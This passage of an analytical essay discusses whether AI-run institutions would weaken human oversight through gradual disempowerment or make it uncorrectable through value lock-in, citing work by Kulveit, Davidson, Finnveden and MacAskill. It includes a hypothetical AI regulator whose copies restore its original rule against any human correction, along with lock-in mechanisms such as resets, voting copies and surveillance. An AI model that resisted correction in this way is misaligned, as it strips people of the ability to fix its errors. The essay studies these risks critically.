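Supporters can reply that technical measures could help a rule last longer without making it impossible to change, because they may make changes more difficult or more visible. A president could stop enforcing an ordinary chip-export rule by telling officials to ignore it, as a senior Commerce Department official reportedly did in 2025. If every chip needed a renewal, officials would have to keep issuing licences or arrange an update, and thousands of chip owners would know. Outsiders can also compare versions of a published code, as they could with OpenAI's mission statements when the word "safely" disappeared.

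This reply is convincing for chips that stop working by default, because closing the agency would have immediate consequences. It is much weaker for software, where changing a rule may take one line of text, and for models, where the published code may not match the training. Even with chips, the difficulty depends on who wants the change. A smuggler would find it hard to replace a regulator's key, but a government that could give orders to the chip maker might find replacing the key easier than repealing a statute.

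Hardware also wears out and becomes outdated. Suppose a government stops requiring licences in new chips but leaves the old ones alone, and the world's computing power for AI doubles every year. After three years, the licensed chips would provide at most an eighth of the total, even if they all still worked. To keep the rule in force, legislators would have to require licences in each new generation of chips, and officials would have to check that manufacturers complied.

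## Institutions run by AI: weaker oversight, or oversight that cannot be changed

Even rules built into chips depend on people to renew and enforce them. If AI becomes able to do most of that work, institutions will depend on people far less. Some researchers think governments and companies would then gradually stop serving people whose work they no longer needed. Others think an institution run by AI could keep to its founders' goals for millions of years, whether or not anyone still shared them.

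### Why governments might stop listening

In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Millions of them had just fought in the First World War or made weapons for it. Historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision, but a government has reasons to listen to people whose work, taxes and military service it needs.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could remove those reasons, in a process they call gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a charity that gives career advice, breaks the argument into six claims, which are roughly these:

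1. Economies and governments mostly serve people's interests today, despite many failures.
2. They do so partly because they rely on people as workers, voters and customers.
3. Institutions that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. Competition will push institutions to make the switch anyway, because AI will do the work better.
5. Trouble in one part of society will spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can still lobby governments.
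6. People could therefore lose their influence little by little, perhaps for good.

People can lose control of an institution without any AI system rebelling. Suppose a company lets AI plan its strategy and does well, so its competitors do the same. Years later the board tries to overrule the AI, but the share price collapses because the AI's plan was better. Each decision was sensible, but the board can no longer change the company's direction.

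A regulator could lose control in a similar way. Suppose AI companies start using AI to write 10,000-page safety reports, and the regulator buys AI to read them. At first, officials check a sample by hand. Ten years later, nobody on the staff has ever read a whole report, so an official who doubts the software's assessment has no other way to evaluate the report. The agency still has its legal authority, money and access, but it has lost the skilled people who could judge what a company was doing.

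Gradual disempowerment would also be a common-cause failure. Voters, unions and journalists defend oversight in different ways, but all three have influence partly because governments and companies need people's co-operation. If that need faded, all three would weaken at about the same time.

Countries that depend on oil offer some evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with oil money have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that taxes on AI could put other governments in the same position. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive extensive public services, but they don't elect a national parliament.

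People can have very little influence without being poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost their say in where civilisation is going.

Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. *Position* concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to share the money, and Norway's experience fits that conclusion. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its experience is weaker evidence about a country that needs almost no workers.

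### Could voting, law and ownership keep working?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts much of this argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that people would still own the capital even if nobody earned wages. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers get $60 billion of it. AI then takes over their jobs and raises output to $1 trillion. All the income now goes to the owners of AI and other capital, but a 10% tax would raise $100 billion, much more than the $60 billion workers used to earn.

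There would be plenty of money to tax. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes letting AI agents operate through their own corporations, notes that governments could tax those corporations and redistribute the proceeds. It adds that other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies. But taxes also depend on politics, because someone has to vote for them, and the owners would have far more money than before to spend on opposing them.

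Davidson is more convincing about who would lose power. The people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. He thinks that if AI did what its operators wanted, power would probably end up with a small group of people rather than with nobody. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times more likely than every human losing power even though the technical problem of controlling AI has been solved.

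This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does little to show that oversight would survive. If a few dozen executives and officials kept all the power, nobody outside their projects could correct them, even if they firmly controlled their AI.

Defenders of the original argument also doubt that leaders have as much choice as Davidson thinks. Suppose two companies compete, and one lets its AI act at once while the other waits a day for a person to approve each decision. The second company's managers stay in control, but the company loses its customers. Davidson sketches a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies, in which cautious people start fewer AI businesses and so own a shrinking share of the economy, while everyone else finds reasons to think that handing over control is fine. He says he found this version of the argument more convincing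 than he had expected.

Elections might not help much either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) observes that countries with free and fair elections still have huge inequalities of wealth and influence, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to control the power of technology companies and their AI. That goes too far, because rich industries sometimes lose. The big airlines failed to stop deregulation, and AI super PACs often lost in the 2026 elections. But in both cases the economy needed the voters, so these examples may not show what elections could do if it no longer did.

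Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the main accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and this can send a technology in a new direction. He is surely right that a society wouldn't slide into disaster without objecting, but resistance can fail. When English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods, Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers.

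Many forms of resistance also work only while someone needs the people resisting. A strike would not worry an employer who could replace the strikers with AI the next morning. This is a problem for another of Davidson's suggestions, to leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand it better and can use AI to help. If their bargaining power shrinks in the meantime, they will be less able to act on that understanding.

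*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it. The argument about gradual disempowerment better explains how people could lose influence than why they could never regain it. Many past governments ignored most of their people but eventually reformed or fell.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

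In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that this AI would make it possible to build an institution, such as a government, that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, but they don't claim that anyone will build one.

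Their argument has three steps. The institution has to preserve an exact account of its goals, carry them out competently, and stop anyone from disrupting it. Each step would remove something that has ended or changed governments in the past:

| Step | What has changed past governments | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the goals | People forget or dispute what the founders meant | Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about gene editing | A stored AI that understands the goals can answer new questions |
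| Preserve the goals | Leaders age and die | Stalin's successor denounced him three years after his death | AI does not age, and operators can copy it |
| Carry them out | Supporters change sides | In 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup collapsed | AI soldiers and officials share the institution's goals |
| Prevent disruption | New technology spreads new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The institution controls new technology or halts it |
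| Prevent disruption | Foreigners invade | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | One power dominates the world |

Ageing may do less to end dictators' rule than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

#### Keeping the goals intact

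A written constitution preserves its words, but people still argue about what they mean. In *Slaughter*, Supreme Court justices disagreed about what the founders thought of a president's power to dismiss officials. A stored AI could settle such questions if the founders had spent years explaining their views to it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

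The stored AI would be a very long string of ones and zeros, any of which could get damaged. Digital error correction can repair such damage, and the simplest method is to keep several copies. Suppose a computer stores a 1 in three places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of flipping to 0 during a year. If the computer finds 1, 0, 1 at the end of the year, it goes with the majority and changes the 0 back to a 1.

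The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With nine copies, it falls to about one in 80 million. If the computer repaired the nine copies every year, the digit would have about a 1% chance of ever being wrong in a million years. Real storage is much more reliable than this, and engineers have codes that need far less extra space.

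The yearly repair is as important as the copies. If nobody compared the three copies for a century, the damage would build up until the majority was wrong about 40% of the time. The copies also have to be kept in different places, since one fire could otherwise destroy all three.

#### Carrying the goals out

Perfect storage doesn't guarantee loyal behaviour, because an AI official would have to learn about a changing world, and what it learned might change its goals. The paper suggests several defences. The institution could reset its AI systems often, have many copies vote on hard decisions, and use a fresh copy of the original to judge whether an experienced copy had drifted. If an idea kept changing the judges' minds, the institution could avoid that idea, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

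Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the other two, because they can't rule out every possible cause of drift. The step also requires a solution to the alignment problem, which nobody has yet. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could survive by letting nothing change.

#### Preventing disruption

For the last step, they assume that the institution already has more military and economic power than everyone else combined. It could then assign an AI to watch each person. At the 2022 prices they cite, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. That is several times what the world economy produces per person. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that rate, the yearly cost would fall to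 between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

An institution wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who could hold on for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a 95% chance of getting through each period, they would have a 70% chance of lasting 1,270 years. Their hazard rate, the risk of losing power in a given year, would fall over time. A new AI regulator would benefit from the same pattern, but the mechanism does not favour good institutions over bad ones.

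### Doubts about lock-in

Robin Hanson rejected an earlier version of this claim, from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that companies, cities and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values often change. He adds that software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He thinks values would stay stable only if one power took over the world, and he doubts that a single AI would quickly become strong enough to do that.

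Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, because they rely on resets and supervision as well as on AI's long life. But resets don't keep software useful, since old software usually fails because everything around it has changed while it has stayed the same. Rules become obsolete in the same way. An institution would have to keep learning to stay competent, and they see the risk of drift in learning. It could avoid this problem by stopping the rest of the world from changing, but only if it already ruled the world.

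Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes MacAskill's book on different grounds, for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and ignoring the institutions that let many values coexist. If those institutions lasted, no single power would be able to fix its values for everyone. This is a reason to think lock-in is avoidable, though it doesn't show that lock-in is impossible.

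### Where the two arguments conflict

Both arguments begin with institutions that no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such institutions would drift away from human purposes, because competition would reward whoever cared least about those purposes. According to Finnveden and colleagues, such an institution could keep the same purpose indefinitely, because no worker, soldier or successor could change it. The conclusions differ mainly because competition drives the first process and has ended in the second. The two processes could happen in turn if competition took power away from most people and the winner then made its position permanent.

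These two concerns conflict more directly over what to do. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment will want to keep people in important jobs, where they can refuse to co-operate. But people are also the reason agencies get captured, redirected and abolished, so those who want oversight to last will be tempted to replace them with AI.

### A regulator that nobody can bribe or correct

Suppose a group of countries hands the regulation of AI to an AI system. Companies can't sway it with job offers, and no president can dismiss it. Its founding rule requires it to block any model that could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The founders forgot about attacks on computer systems, so it lets through models that could shut down power grids and hospitals. Nobody can correct this omission, because if anyone alters the rule, copies on five continents restore the original.

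Error correction makes this worse because the copies all contain the same rule, which doesn't cover computer attacks, and they protect it from every later change, including the one that would fix it.

A hypothetical human agency starts with the same faulty rule. It works for 18 years and then collapses, perhaps because the industry has captured it, and legislators take two years to rebuild it. This happens every 20 years. Legislators also fix the rule the first time they rebuild the agency.

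Suppose each year without an agency carries a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster. The faulty rule carries a smaller yearly risk for as long as it lasts, and there is no other danger. This table gives the chance of at least one disaster, using invented figures for the faulty rule's risk:

| Period | AI regulator, rule adds 0.5% a year | Human agency, same rule | AI regulator, rule adds 0.1% a year | Human agency, same rule |
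|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| 50 years | 22% | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 100 years | 39% | 25% | 10% | 20% |

With the more serious error, the AI regulator is slightly safer than the human agency for the first 20 years but much more dangerous over a century. With the smaller error, it is safer throughout. The human agency's gaps add an average risk of about 0.2% a year, so the AI regulator is safer in the long run only if its permanent error adds less than that.

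The comparison is too favorable to the human agency in one respect, because legislators can make new mistakes when they rebuild an agency. If every rebuilt agency had an error as bad as the first, the human agency would be more dangerous in every row of the table, so rebuilding helps only if people learn from what went wrong.

But the founders of the AI regulator would have to get everything important right the first time. The EU amended its AI Act within two years, and Congress's 1986 email rule looked sensible until people stopped deleting their messages. A detailed rule about a fast-changing technology is very unlikely to stay free of serious errors for a century.

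Better AI could avoid some of these errors. If the founders told the regulator to follow what they meant rather than what they wrote, it would probably work out that they didn't want hospitals shut down. But it would still carry out the founders' intentions even if those were wrong. The framers of the US Constitution deliberately barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. If they had left out the date and entrusted the clause to an incorruptible AI that understood them perfectly, the AI would still be protecting the slave trade.

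### Keeping the power to correct

Stable oversight could mean keeping particular rules in force, or keeping people able to change rules that turn out to be wrong. The AI regulator in the example enforces its rules perfectly but makes it impossible for people to change them. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this distinction, and think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection.

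Germany's constitution works a little like this. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament can amend most of it, but no majority may abolish the principle of democracy, a limit meant to keep the rest open to change.

To preserve the power to correct mistakes, an institution has to preserve some rules, because a vote needs rules about who may take part, how officials count the votes, and who has to obey the result. Those rules can also contain errors. Swiss men voted against letting women vote in national elections in 1959, then approved it in 1971. They could do so because the constitution let voters change who could vote. An AI that permanently enforced the original rule on who could vote would have kept women out.

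Leaving those rules open to change has the opposite danger, because a procedure that can change everything can also be used to abolish itself. In March 1933, with Communist members under arrest or in hiding and Nazi paramilitaries in the building, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a version of this problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to stop someone from locking in everything else. Hanson, who quotes the passage, replies that a central power strong enough to protect open debate might itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. This is a serious objection to a single world guardian, but a weaker one to many separate institutions that protect their own procedures, which is closer to what Crooked Timber describes.

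Some rules have to be more stable than others, but they can be few, and drafters can make them easier to change in one direction than the other. A constitution could let a simple majority give more people the vote and make it much harder to take the vote away. It could also slow amendments down. Sweden's parliament has to pass most constitutional amendments twice, with a general election in between, so a majority that wins one election can't remove the means of correcting it before the next.

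The gradual disempowerment argument raises the harder problem that people can keep a legal power but lose the ability to use it. Voters might have the legal right to amend the AI regulator's rule but depend on the regulator's own reports to learn whether the rule was working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the influence that matters as a practical ability to challenge decisions and revise arrangements, which a legal right alone doesn't provide.

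Practice can help officials keep the skills they need to oversee AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot can erode their skills. Officials could similarly inspect some AI models themselves every year and compare their findings with those of the AI-run regulator. These inspections would cost money and cause delays, and competition would push governments to drop them, so the law would have to require them.

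Even if the power to correct the AI regulator is well designed, a captured legislature can weaken the regulator's rule by the same procedure a wise one would use to fix it. Letting people correct the regulator therefore brings back some hazard rate, and no design can reduce that rate to zero without making the regulator's mistakes permanent.

AI could still make it harder to weaken oversight out of public view. An AI regulator could refuse any instruction that the legislature had not passed and published, such as the instruction that paused CAISSI's public reports. Politicians could still order the regulator to stop reporting, but only through a public vote.
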